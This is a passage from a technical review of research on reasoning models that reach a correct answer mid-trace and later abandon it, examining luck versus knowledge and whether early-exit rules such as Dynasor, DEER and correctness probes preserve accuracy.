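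But models don't guess uniformly on mathematics problems. Suppose a counting problem leaves a model with three candidates, depending on how it treats the overlap between groups, and one of the three is right on 60% of such problems. If the model reaches all three and then settles on one at random, it abandons the right answer on 0.6 × 2/3 = 40% of problems. Narrowing 1,000 possible answers to three takes some knowledge, but the model has no information that favours one of the three, so the right answer is still a lucky hit.

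Bachmann and colleagues found lucky answers among traces that ended correctly on AIME 2024. They classed a final answer as a guess if the potential, the model's chance of success from a given point, was still below 5% just before the end. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B correctly answered 80, but nothing in its working led to that number, and the model wrote that it was guessing.

The analysis included only problems that the model sometimes failed. Guesses made up 20% of correct traces for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 14% for Qwen2.5-7B, neither of which is a reasoning model. Among reasoning models, the share was 10% for Qwen3-0.6B and 0% for Qwen3-32B. On MATH-500, the share was below 2% for all six models tested. Some answers counted as guesses may not be, because a model could also reason soundly up to a final calculation that it usually gets wrong.

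These figures describe final answers. A trace offers many more chances for a lucky intermediate answer, so the share of lucky hits among abandoned answers could be higher. The risk seems small for larger models and easier problems.

On GPQA Diamond, Bachmann and colleagues raised the threshold to 25% because random guessing succeeds that often. By this looser standard, 19% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct traces and 17.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's were guesses. On AIME 2024, the shares were 20% for Qwen and 6% for Llama, so only Llama had a noticeably higher share of guesses on the multiple-choice questions.

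A right answer that the model has not yet written is harder to put down to copying. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured how often this happens for three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They cut traces at regular intervals, forced an answer at each cut and checked whether the right answer already appeared in the visible text. If a(r) is accuracy after a fraction r of the trace, and g(r) is the share of those right answers that the text already contained, their score is

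∫ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr

The integral runs from no reasoning to the full trace. A model scores high if it can often answer correctly before the answer appears in its text.

| Model | Grade-school problems, English | AIME problems, English |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 14 billion | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 32 billion | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The grade-school problems require a number, not a multiple-choice answer, so blind luck cannot explain these scores. The models must have worked out many answers before writing them, or remembered some from training. Liu and colleagues also found signs of such memorization. On AIME, the models rarely gave a right answer that they had not already written. A right forced answer on problems this hard is therefore more likely to repeat a number from the model's earlier reasoning. Whether it was luck depends on how the model arrived at that number.

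### How long does the answer last?

An answer that the model favours for one sentence is more likely to be a chance hit than one it keeps for fifty. Datta and colleagues define a brief flip as one where the forced answer changes for at most three sentences and then returns to its previous value. They found about three per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, with averages from 1.0 to 5.8 depending on the model and question type. The average was higher on harder sets, at 6.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, 6.6 on GPQA Diamond and 7.1 on AIME 2026.

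Datta and colleagues recorded the most probable answer on both types of question, so these flips do not come from randomness in choosing the forced answer. Near ties could explain many of them. If the model gives option B a probability of 41% and option C 40%, a sentence that barely changes either probability can reverse their order.

The smoothing described in the first section is meant to remove these flips, since a new answer counts only after it has held for k sentences in a row. Suppose the forced answers are C, C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, and k is 3. The smoothed answer stays at C until the third D, then changes to D. If B is right, smoothing has removed an abandoned correct answer from the trajectory.

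Smoothing reduced the average number of changes per trace from 10.9 to 1.5 on GPQA Diamond and from 10.8 to 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Most changes on hard questions are therefore too brief to count as abandoning a settled answer, so an abandonment rate that includes them is probably too high.

The answers that survive smoothing could still be luck. A trace with 1.5 changes can visit up to 2.5 different options, as many as a model guessing blindly would need to match Qwen3's rate on GPQA. That comparison overstates the case for luck, because smoothing would also remove some of the abandoned correct answers that guessing would need to account for. But if a model guessed and kept each guess for ten sentences, its guesses would survive any reasonable smoothing rule.

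Models also do not stick to right answers more consistently than wrong ones. Bachmann and colleagues measured how often continuations from different points in a trace reached the original trace's final answer. This rate changed in a similar way along the trace for right and wrong answers, and the models sometimes settled on a wrong answer very early.

### Does it come back?

A model that is only guessing should not keep getting the same question right. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) applies this idea to test scores by asking a model the same question several times. With five options, a model that guesses blindly has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten, and a 0.6% chance of being right at least six times.

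Researchers could test an abandoned answer in the same way, by cutting the trace at the right answer and making the model answer from there ten times. But the calculation assumes that the guesses are independent. A model that always picks the letter A when it is unsure will answer A all ten times, and sometimes A will be right. Shuffling the options between attempts would expose this preference.

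A second way to test repeatability is to run the whole question again. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, did this with Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google. It followed the method of Ballon and colleagues, forcing an answer after each tenth of the trace, and looked for what it calls "fragile correctness", a state in which the model favours the right answer but further reasoning can move it away.

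| Questions | Number tested | Right answers lost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 122 | 12.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 57 | 28.8% |
| Both | 1,198 | 179 | 14.9% |

The post notes that these losses could be guesses that happened to be right, and the chance formula supports this caution. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options, a model guessing at random would lose 28.8% of right answers if it visited an average of 2.15 options. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten, it would lose 12.2% if it visited an average of 2.22. The gap between the two sets is almost exactly what the difference in the number of options would produce. However, Gemma was not guessing on every question, and GPQA Diamond is harder, which could also explain the gap.

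When Gemma was rerun on the questions where it had lost a right answer, it lost the right answer again in 46.8% of cases, far more often than on control questions where it had originally ended right or been wrong throughout. In about a quarter of all cases, it gave the right answer a probability above 0.9 before losing it again.

The repeat rate shows that losses depend on the question, but perhaps only because some questions are hard for the model. Suppose Gemma answers 68% of the questions steadily and wavers on the other 32%, where it loses the right answer by chance in 46.8% of traces. The loss rate over all questions is then 15%, and the repeat rate on questions with a loss is 46.8%. These figures almost exactly match those in the post, even though every right answer the model loses in this example is a lucky hit.

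Blind guessing among all the listed options is a less likely explanation. Two-thirds of the lost answers came from MMLU-Pro. On a question with ten options, a model would have to visit between five and six of them in one trace to lose the right answer 46.8% of the time by chance. A model wavering among two or three plausible options would need far fewer visits.

The cases with high confidence look more like knowledge, since a model that is undecided between options should not give one of them a probability above 0.9. But they make up only a quarter of the original losses, or just under 4% of all questions, and the author expects that Gemma mostly had low confidence in the correct answers it abandoned.

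A model can also be highly confident in a wrong answer. Scalena and colleagues counted an intermediate answer as a mid-guess only if the model's confidence in it passed a threshold set between its confidence without reasoning and its confidence after the full trace. Most traces on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, still contained mid-guesses when the threshold was 70% of the way from the first level to the second. Nearly all of their traces ended with the correct answer, so the abandoned mid-guesses were wrong. GPT-OSS-20B had few of these on AIME 2025, while Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-14B had more.

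Interpreting the Gemma result requires knowing how often the model gave a wrong option a probability above 0.9 and then abandoned it. When a four-option question ends wrong, the options the model didn't choose are the right one and two wrong ones. If the model favoured and then abandoned wrong options about twice as often as the right one, it was no more likely to favour the right option temporarily than either of the other two.

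Mathematics provides better evidence of repetition. On each of five problems, the small distilled model that Zhou and colleagues tested reached the right answer and then abandoned it in at least five of eight separate traces. Blind guessing would almost never produce the right number that often, so the model can reliably reach the right answer on those problems, even though it often abandons it.

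Caldarella and colleagues also compared traces that VL-Rethinker generated on MathVision with three random seeds. The model tended to solve the same questions early from one seed to another. They conclude that sampling noise is not the main influence on when a right answer first appears. But they assigned the maximum length to questions that the model never solved, so some of this agreement may only reflect which questions the model could solve at all.

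### Reasoning on from the right answer

A commenter on the Gemma post pointed out that rerunning the whole question may reveal more about the question than about the moment when the model had the right answer. The commenter proposed keeping the trace up to that moment, removing the text that forced an answer, and sampling many continuations. If most of them ended in wrong answers, that would suggest the right answer was fragile.

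The author agreed that this would add some evidence but said it would not rule out guessing. On a hard question, the model might guess right partway through. Most continuations from there would end in a wrong answer because the model cannot solve the problem, and the result would look the same as fragile correctness.

The author's objection applies if most continuations end in a wrong answer. The result is much more informative if most of them reach the correct one, especially when compared with the success rate from the start of the question. The table gives invented examples for a trace that ended in a wrong answer.

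| Success rate from the start | Success rate from the right forced answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | The forced answer was a passing guess |
| 30% | 90% | The reasoning found the answer, and the model later lost it |
| 90% | 90% | The model could already solve the problem, but this trace went wrong |

The continuations that Zhou and colleagues sampled on MATH-500 are a version of this test. They ended in the correct answer 96.4% of the time, so most correct forced answers on those problems were not passing guesses. But nearly all of the original traces had also ended correctly, and the few correct answers that the model later abandoned could be much less secure than average.

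In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) came closest to applying the commenter's proposal to whole traces. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 180 mathematics problems, mostly with reasoning mode off. They sampled 50 continuations from each step of every trace. They also tested the smallest model with reasoning mode on, using problems from two AIME years and GSM8K.

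They then sorted the traces by how the success rate changed. One of their six patterns, "reached high but ends low", is the best description so far of an answer that a model favoured and then lost. A step counts as high only if the researchers can be confident that its true success rate is above 50%, which takes at least 32 successes out of 50. A single lucky forced answer could not meet that standard, because the continuations must also end in the correct answer.

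A trace can still match this pattern even if the model has no special tendency to abandon answers. If the success rate at some step is 70%, 30% of the traces that continue from there will end in a wrong answer. It is still reasonable to say that the model favoured the right answer at that step, since it would have given that answer more often than not.

Du and colleagues found that turning on reasoning mode raised the share of traces whose success rate was high throughout from 24% to 61%. Nearly all of this increase was matched by a drop in traces whose success rate was never high. When the smallest model succeeds with reasoning, its success rate is therefore usually high from the first step, so a correct answer forced early in such a trace is unlikely to be luck.

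They also measured how often continuations reached the wrong answer that the original trace ended with. With reasoning mode on, the model was heading for that answer from the first step in only 12.4% of failing traces. In 59%, the chance of reaching it rose gradually. The wrong answer was therefore not settled at the start of most failing traces, and the model may have favoured the right answer, or a different wrong one, earlier. These results exclude the longest traces, about a fifth of the total, in which the model may abandon correct answers more often.

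Du and colleagues show that reading a trace is an unreliable way to tell guesses from knowledge, although it takes less compute than sampling dozens of continuations from every step. In one trace, the model wrote two sentences questioning whether it had made an error. One made no difference to its chance of reaching its final answer, and the other raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. When they asked other models to identify the steps that mattered using only the text, the best one without special training got about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

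### Free-form and multiple-choice questions

Caldarella and colleagues argue more directly against luck. In their image results, 24% of the free-form questions solved at some point ended with a wrong answer, compared with 11% of the multiple-choice questions. Random changes of answer should produce the opposite gap, so the researchers conclude that the early correct answers are not due to chance.

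The comparison is not convincing because the two groups of questions also differ in difficulty. The percentages are shares of the questions that the model solved at some point, so they depend on how many it ended up getting right. Suppose models abandon a right answer on 10% of all questions in both formats. If their final answers are right on 80% of the multiple-choice questions, they abandon right answers on 10 of every 90 they solved, or 11%. If their final answers are right on 32% of the free-form questions, the share is 10 of every 42, or 24%. A difference in accuracy could therefore produce the whole gap, although the difference in this example is large.

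Two of the image sets, AI2D and MMStar, contain only multiple-choice questions, so comparing them shows how much the share of solved questions that ended wrong varies within one format. Averaged over the five models, final accuracy was 82.6% on AI2D and 63.1% on MMStar. The share was about twice as high on MMStar, the harder set (14.0%, compared with 6.7% on AI2D), a difference nearly as large as the one between formats.

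Trace length matters too, because every extra line gives the model another forced answer and so another opportunity to be right once. R1-VL averaged 45.0 lines on MathVision, a mathematics set that includes free-form questions, but only 11.8 on AI2D. Two models with similar accuracy show the effect on the same questions:

| Model and questions | Average lines | Final accuracy | Abandonment rate |
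|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM, AI2D | 3.7 | 83.3% | 3.9% |
| VL-Rethinker, AI2D | 15.0 | 83.6% | 7.1% |
| DualMind-VLM, MMStar | 6.1 | 64.4% | 7.1% |
| VL-Rethinker, MMStar | 17.2 | 63.0% | 13.7% |

The model with longer traces abandoned nearly twice as many right answers, although the format was the same and accuracy was nearly the same. The two models were also trained differently, so length may not be the only cause.

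Caldarella and colleagues found the same gap between formats in text-only models, but their free-form questions came from AIME 2025 and their multiple-choice questions from GPQA, so subject, difficulty and length changed along with the format. Qwen3's traces were three times as long on AIME.

So the comparison of 24% with 11% adds little. Models also abandon some right answers on free-form questions, which is better evidence because it rules out blind guessing on those questions, as the AIME calculation did. The models could still be wavering among a few plausible candidates. A fairer comparison would give a model the same questions with and without answer options, and match the number of forced answers per trace.

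### Criteria for knowledge

"Knowledge" can mean several things here, and some are easier to establish than others. The table arranges four criteria from weakest to strongest.

| Criterion | What it would show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer turns up among abandoned answers more often than blind luck allows | The model can produce the answer | Met on open-ended mathematics, but not established on GPQA |
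| It lasts for several sentences and returns when the model has to answer again from the same point | The model held the answer for a time | Partly met |
| Most continuations from that point end right, and more than from the start of the question | The model favoured the answer | Met for most right forced answers on MATH-500, but unclear for the abandoned ones |
| The model's activations or choices rank it above the wrong answer that replaced it | The model had information that could have kept the answer | Not established |

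The evidence for the first criterion is weaker on multiple-choice questions, because luck alone would produce rates close to those researchers have found. The best sign of more than luck comes from Han and colleagues' probe. When it did not favour the model's final answer, it favoured the right answer more often than it would have by chance. As an earlier section explained, though, the probe may only have detected which option the model was about to mention.

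For the second criterion, smoothing shows that most changes of answer are brief, but some last. Gemma's repeated losses show that the right answer often returns in a new trace, but they don't show whether it would return from the same point in the old one. A study could settle this with little extra work by reporting the abandonment rate after smoothing and repeating each forced answer with the options shuffled.

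The third criterion would separate most chance hits from answers the model favoured. Applying it requires running continuations from the points where a forced answer was right in traces that ended wrong, then comparing their success rate with the rate from the start of each question. The fourth would require either a correctness probe that compares the two answers within a single trace or a test in which the model sees both answers and chooses one.

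The invented trace in the first section shows how an answer can meet one criterion and fail the others. The forced answer, 24, was right, and probably not by pure chance, because the model only had to add two numbers already in the trace. But the answer lasted for one sentence, and most continuations from that point ended with the wrong answer, 28.

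## Does stopping early save the right answer?

If a model reaches the right answer and later abandons it, ending the trace in between would save that answer. Oracle stopping always does this, but only because it uses the known right answer to choose when to stop. A practical early-exit rule can use only the trace or the activations, so it will sometimes stop a model that was about to correct a mistake.

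When a rule ends a trace and takes the model's current answer, it prevents any loss that would have followed but forgoes any correction. The earlier identity for gained and lost answers therefore becomes

accuracy with the rule = final accuracy + losses prevented − corrections forgone

In the first section's example, a model ends with 62 right answers out of 100 after gaining 30 and losing 8. Stopping before any reasoning prevents all 8 losses but also all 30 corrections, which leaves 40 right answers. A more selective rule might prevent 5 losses and 2 corrections, for a total of 65. A third rule might stop only traces whose answers would not have changed. It could save a lot of text without lowering accuracy, but it would not prevent any of the 8 losses.

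How sure a rule needs to be depends on what the model would do next. Let p be the chance that the current answer is right, s the chance that further reasoning would spoil a right answer, and c the chance that it would correct a wrong one. Stopping raises accuracy on average if ps is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

p > c / (c + s)

Suppose c, the chance that further reasoning corrects a wrong answer, is 20%. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues on MATH-500, a small model whose forced answer was right still finished with a wrong one 3.6% of the time. With that value of s, stopping is better than continuing only if the current answer has at least an 85% chance of being right. Caldarella and colleagues' figures for Qwen3 on GPQA give an s of 28%, which lowers the threshold to 42%. Early exit would therefore help much more if the high estimates of abandonment are correct.

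The abandonment rate also limits the possible gain, because stopping early can only save correct answers that the model would otherwise abandon. For small models on MATH-500, a stopping rule could add only about 2 to 3 points, even if it never stopped a model before it corrected a wrong answer.

### Waiting for the answer to settle

One family of rules stops when the forced answer has stayed the same for a while. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, built such a rule into Dynasor, a system for running language models. Every 64 tokens, Dynasor adds the sentence about suddenly having the answer that Caldarella and colleagues later borrowed, records the model's answer and deletes both. It then calculates

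C = (number of the last w answers that match the latest one) / w

Dynasor ends the reasoning when C reaches a set threshold. It ignores any forced answer that contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm", because such words suggest uncertainty.

In the first section's invented trace, the forced answers were 30, 32, 28, 24, 28 and 28. A rule that stops after two matching answers in a row would miss the correct answer, 24, and return 28 at the end.

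The rule stops the model once a forced answer has held long enough. Fu and colleagues found that forced answers tend to settle whether they are right or wrong. Their theoretical analysis shows that as an answer persists, it converges on the one the full trace would have given, which may be wrong. A rule that predicted the final answer perfectly would therefore never save a right answer that the model goes on to abandon. The rule can save one only when it predicts the final answer incorrectly, because the right answer held long enough to trigger the stop but the model would later have dropped it.

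Stopping early could eliminate much of the text a model writes. On problems from the AMC, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a median of 2,700 tokens but could give the right answer after a median of 830. Fu and colleagues report that Dynasor reduced computation by up to 50% with no drop in accuracy. That figure covers several reasoning methods, including some that sample many solutions and compare them, so it doesn't describe single traces alone.

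### Does this kind of rule increase abandonment?

Caldarella and colleagues tested a similar rule on models that reason about images. They forced an answer after every line and stopped when the answer had stayed the same for K steps in a row. They conclude that stopping early shortens traces but makes abandonment more common. The last column of the table gives their accuracy and abandonment rates.

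| Stopping rule | Average lines | Accuracy | Abandonment rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full trace) | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% | 76.6% |
| Unchanged for 5 steps | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% | 82.7% |
| Unchanged for 2 steps | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% | 77.3% |

The sum is, by definition, the share of questions the model answered correctly at some point in the trace. Cutting a trace short can remove correct intermediate answers but cannot add any, so the sum should never rise above 76.6%.

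Stopping early can raise the abandonment rate a little. If a model goes from right to wrong and back to right, stopping it while it is wrong turns a recovered answer into an abandoned one. But with an accuracy of 64.3%, the rate could be at most 76.6 − 64.3 = 12.3%. The limit for the two-step rule is 13.4%. The published rates exceed these limits by 6.1 and 0.7 points, more than rounding can explain.

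Right answers that appear only after the cut can't explain the excess, because the 76.6% already includes them. Caldarella and colleagues may have generated new traces for each rule, but a 6-point difference would be surprising in an average over thousands of questions. They may also have forced the answers again with some randomness, which would give the model extra chances to be right. The cause is unclear from their description of the experiment, so the rise from 10.1% to 18.4% is not good evidence that early stopping increases abandonment.

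The accuracy figures don't depend on the method of counting abandonment. The five-step rule removed 48% of the lines and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while the two-step rule removed 70% and lowered it by 3.3 points. If the traces were the same with and without early stopping, each rule prevented more corrections of wrong answers than abandonments of right ones.

### Waiting for a confident answer

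A model can give the same answer many times without much confidence, or give an answer once with high confidence. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, use confidence as the signal. Their method, DEER, needs no training. It watches for points where the model is about to change direction, such as the word "Wait", and has the model write a trial answer there. As *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes, DEER takes the probability of the most likely token at each position in the trial answer and averages them:

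C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

If C exceeds a threshold, the reasoning ends. Otherwise the model continues from where it was.

Averaging can hide doubt about the part of an answer that matters. Suppose the model is certain of nine of an answer's ten tokens because they are brackets, symbols or undisputed digits. If it gives the remaining digit a probability of only 0.5, C is still 0.95.

A related rule stops the model when its average entropy falls below a threshold. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads the probability over several. Neither rule can distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one, and Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rises during a trace whether the answer is right or wrong.

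Some models are also too confident for this to work well. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, note that the Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. For these models, DEER also requires the model to produce its end-of-reasoning marker after the trial answer. When Xiang and colleagues tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500, the marker, which reflects when the model has been trained to stop, gave higher accuracy than confidence did.

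Xiang and colleagues' method looks for signs of reflection in the trace, then checks whether the reasoning so far is enough to derive the answer. It shortened Qwen3's reasoning by 28.9–34.9% with what they call minimal performance loss.

Yang and colleagues report that DEER shortened traces by an average of 19.1–80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3–5.0% across 11 models and 10 benchmarks.

### Waiting for a confident probe

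A stopping rule can use a correctness probe instead of the model's stated probabilities. This is the most direct way to save right answers, because the probe estimates p, the chance that the current answer is right. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MATH with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They checked the written answers in each trace in order and took the first one that the probe scored above a threshold.

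| Threshold | Accuracy | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 88.6% | – |
| 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
| 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

With a threshold of 0.8, accuracy fell to 87.4%. Stopping every trace after the same number of written answers gave about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens, so the probe helps choose where to stop.

But stopping early did not make the model more accurate than letting it finish. Even at a threshold of 0.9 or higher, where the rule should prevent few corrections, accuracy only matched that of the full trace. Zhou and colleagues measured a loss rate of 2.2% for a distilled Llama model of the same size on MATH-500, so there may have been few correct answers to save. The probe may also have missed most of the answers that the model would lose, or the rule may have prevented some losses and an equal number of corrections.

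Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 555 more tokens on multiple-choice questions and 847 on mathematics after its forced answer had changed for the last time. Cutting this text would leave every final answer unchanged, including wrong answers that had replaced right ones. It would also require seeing the rest of the trace to know that the answer doesn't change again.

They therefore trained a probe to predict, after each sentence, whether the current answer would match the final one. Stopping when the probe was confident saved about 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Saving 1,000 tokens on mathematics lowered it by about 4 points. For the same number of tokens saved, the probe did much better than a baseline rule that stopped at random. A single probe trained on all four kinds of task did about as well as a separate one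 for each.

Boppana and colleagues also trained their probe to predict the final answer, and used that prediction once the probe's confidence reached 95%. The table gives the resulting accuracy as a percentage of the model's accuracy with its full trace.

| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Share of full-trace accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
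| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The 68% saving that Boppana and colleagues highlight comes from fairly easy questions on which DeepSeek-R1's answer was often predictable from the start. Even on those questions, the rule lost 3.3% of the right answers. The only gain is the 100.8% on GPQA Diamond. The full set has 198 questions, so a 0.8% increase is fewer than two additional right answers if each question counts once.

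If a probe trained to predict the model's final answer were perfect, using it to stop early would leave accuracy unchanged. Such probes are useful for cutting text that doesn't affect the outcome, but not for saving a correct answer that the model is going to abandon.

### Stopping at a written answer

Kang and colleagues used a simpler signal, the appearance of an answer in the text. They trained a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model to detect whether each line of a trace stated a candidate answer. The basic version of their method stops the reasoning at the first candidate answer.

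Some questions benefit from more checking, so a second small model is trained to predict from the question alone whether a trace would correct a wrong candidate answer. If it predicts a correction, the main model may continue until its third candidate. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with the reduction in tokens in brackets.

| Questions | Full trace | First candidate only | First or third candidate |
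|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% (28.7%) | 79.6% (21.6%) |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% (23.2%) | 65.8% (21.7%) |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% (36.5%) | 89.4% (34.1%) |
| MATH500 | 97.4% | 94.4% (49.4%) | 96.0% (37.6%) |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% (28.4%) | 78.4% (19.1%) |
| Average | 84.7% | 80.9% (29.9%) | 81.8% (24.5%) |

Accuracy fell on every set. The second small model reduced the average drop from 3.8 points to 2.9, but slightly increased the drop on the AMC. Kang and colleagues could adjust how readily the two small models act to save 12.0% of tokens with a drop of about 1 point, or 40.7% with a drop of 8.1 points.

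The accounting identity gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy the basic version should lose. Stopping at the first candidate prevents all later corrections and losses, so accuracy should fall by the amount that rechecking normally adds. Rechecking added 1.4 to 3.5 points for the eight models that Kang and colleagues studied. The actual drop of 3.8 points is a little larger, perhaps because the detector sometimes mistook an intermediate value for an answer and ended the trace too soon.

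Zhang and colleagues' rule saved 24% of tokens and lost 0.4 points of accuracy, while Kang and colleagues' rule saved 24.5% and lost 2.9 points. But Kang and colleagues' average includes much harder problems. On MATH500 alone, their rule saved 37.6% of tokens and lost 1.4 points. The models also differ, so the two results don't show how much of Zhang and colleagues' advantage comes from using a probe.

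### Predicting a loss before it happens

All the rules so far check whether the current answer is right or final. A rule for saving right answers should ideally check whether the model is about to abandon one. The LessWrong post *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer* trained probes on Gemma 4 12B to predict this.

The training data came from 150 questions, half from MMLU-Pro and half from GPQA Diamond. They included equal numbers of questions on which Gemma had lost a right answer, ended right or been wrong throughout. The author ran each question ten times and recorded activations at nine points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the trace, which gave 13,500 examples. Four kinds of probe learned to predict different things:

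- whether the current answer was right
- whether the answer would change
- whether it would change to a wrong one
- whether the current answer was right and the final one would be wrong

The second kind made the most accurate predictions but was the least useful for stopping. A likely reason is that it also flags wrong answers that the model is about to correct, when it should continue. The fourth kind, which predicts the loss of a right answer, worked best. Stopping when it predicted one raised accuracy by at most 5.2% on questions where Gemma had lost a right answer, and by at most 8.3% on a narrower group of them. The correctness probe did slightly worse than the fourth kind.

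These gains are small, and they come from questions selected because stopping early might help. Gemma originally lost a right answer on 14.9% of questions. If the 5.2% is in percentage points, the same improvement on all of those questions would raise overall accuracy by 0.8 points, provided the probe gave no false alarms on the other 85%. The figures also come from the best of the 13 layers tested, and picking the best layer afterwards tends to exaggerate a result.

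More training data might help. Only 1,085 of the 13,500 examples (8%) were right answers that Gemma later abandoned, and Gemma had little confidence in most of them. If many were lucky guesses, the activations may have contained little to distinguish them from other guesses.

### When the reasoning doesn't stop

Many early-exit rules end the reasoning by inserting the marker that a model normally writes between its reasoning and its answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that a model may keep reasoning after this marker, in the space meant for the answer, and then write a second marker.

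They tested DEER and Dynasor with four models on grade-school problems, MATH-500, AMC, AIME and GPQA Diamond, and inserted the marker wherever either rule triggered a stop. The table gives averages over the five sets. The two text columns compare the average token counts under the rule with those of the full trace, first for the reasoning alone and then for the reasoning and answer together.

| Model and rule | Reasoning cut | All text cut | Second marker | Change in accuracy |
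|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, DEER | 26% | 19% | 2.2% | −9.2 points |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, Dynasor | 48% | 36% | 2.5% | −8.5 points |
| Distilled Qwen 14B, DEER | 22% | 4% | 16.3% | −3.6 points |
| Distilled Qwen 14B, Dynasor | 45% | 14% | 28.4% | −2.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 32% | 26% | 1.3% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-14B, Dynasor | 64% | 40% | 2.8% | −10.2 points |
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 44% | 9% | 33.9% | +0.1 points |
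| QwQ-32B, Dynasor | 57% | 25% | 22.8% | +1.1 points |

For QwQ-32B, DEER appears to remove 44% of the reasoning, but the answers become so much longer that the real saving is 9%. Counting only the tokens before the end-of-reasoning marker can therefore greatly overstate how much a stopping rule saves.

Koh and colleagues give several reasons to think the extra text is continued reasoning and not just a long answer. It often contains "Wait", which almost disappears after the second marker. It also tends to be longer when the rule cuts more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67 for the distilled 14-billion-parameter model under DEER). In that model's MATH-500 traces, a second marker was rare when the rule removed less than a fifth of the reasoning but appeared in about 40% of cases when it removed more than nine-tenths. A second marker never appeared when the model ended its reasoning by itself.

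To find out why, the researchers increased the model's attention to the inserted marker as it wrote its answer. For the distilled 14-billion-parameter model with DEER, this reduced the share of traces with a second marker from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved the length of the answers. Raising attention to other nearby tokens did not have this effect, so the model apparently continues partly because it gives the marker too little weight. Training may also matter, since QwQ-32B wrote a second marker in 60% of cases even when it had skipped the reasoning, and extra attention to the marker had less effect on it.

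Adding a phrase just before the marker to announce the answer was simpler and also worked, reducing the rate to 0.1%. Preventing the model from writing a second marker did not help, because the model kept reasoning without one and its answers became even longer.

The continued reasoning was often useful. On the 99 MATH-500 traces where the distilled model wrote a second marker, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% when extra attention made the model stop more promptly. On 44 grade-school problems, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 68.2%. Some of the accuracy that Koh and colleagues measured for early exit therefore came from reasoning that continued after the rule should have ended it.

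Even if a rule stops the reasoning at the right moment, the model may keep reasoning after the marker and abandon the right answer there. A rule that has already obtained a trial answer could avoid this by returning that answer directly, as Zhang and colleagues did with written answers.

### Does any rule raise accuracy?

The best evidence that stopping early improves accuracy is DEER's reported gain of 0.3–5.0%, but Koh and colleagues did not reproduce it. In their tests, DEER lowered accuracy for three of the four models and left the fourth almost unchanged. Dynasor also lowered accuracy for three models, but this is a less direct check of the original method because their version inserts the end marker, while the original uses a sentence to force an answer.

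The one noticeable gain was 1.1 points, for QwQ-32B with Dynasor. The average weights the five sets equally, so one more right answer on AIME, which has 30 problems, and one more on the AMC, which has 40, would raise it by 1.2 points. QwQ-32B was one of the two models that most often kept reasoning after the marker. With extra attention to the marker, its accuracy fell to 81.1% with DEER and 80.3% with Dynasor, both below the 83.1% for full traces. Changing the attention may have harmed the answers in other ways, but the 1.1-point gain is weak evidence that stopping helped.

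Even a reliable gain from stopping early would not necessarily come from saving abandoned answers. Most studies limit the length of a trace, and a model may reach the limit before giving a final answer. This happened on the AIME problem described earlier, after the model had calculated 279. An early-exit rule would have gained a point there without preventing any change of answer.

The evidence for frontier models is indirect. The LessWrong post cites Anthropic results in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, at its maximum effort setting than at the next setting down. Choosing the lower setting is a crude form of early stopping, but the two scores come from separate attempts, so they don't show that the model reached a correct solution and then abandoned it.

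A convincing test would apply a stopping rule to complete traces and count two things separately: the right answers it saved by stopping before the model abandoned them, and the right answers it missed by stopping before the model corrected a mistake. None of these studies reports both numbers, so even where accuracy stayed the same, it is unclear whether the rule saved some right answers and lost others or only removed text that didn't affect the answer.

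In several tests, early exit cut the computation used for reasoning by between a fifth and a third with no measured loss of accuracy, and larger cuts are possible if a loss of a few points is acceptable. There is no good evidence yet that any practical rule reliably raises accuracy by stopping a model before it abandons a right answer.

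## Can a better answer be chosen from the middle of a trace?

A stopping rule has to work while the model is still reasoning, before the rest of the trace exists. The alternative is to let the trace finish, collect the answers the model would have given at several points along it, and choose one. Those candidates would include a correct answer that the model had abandoned.

### Voting over continuations

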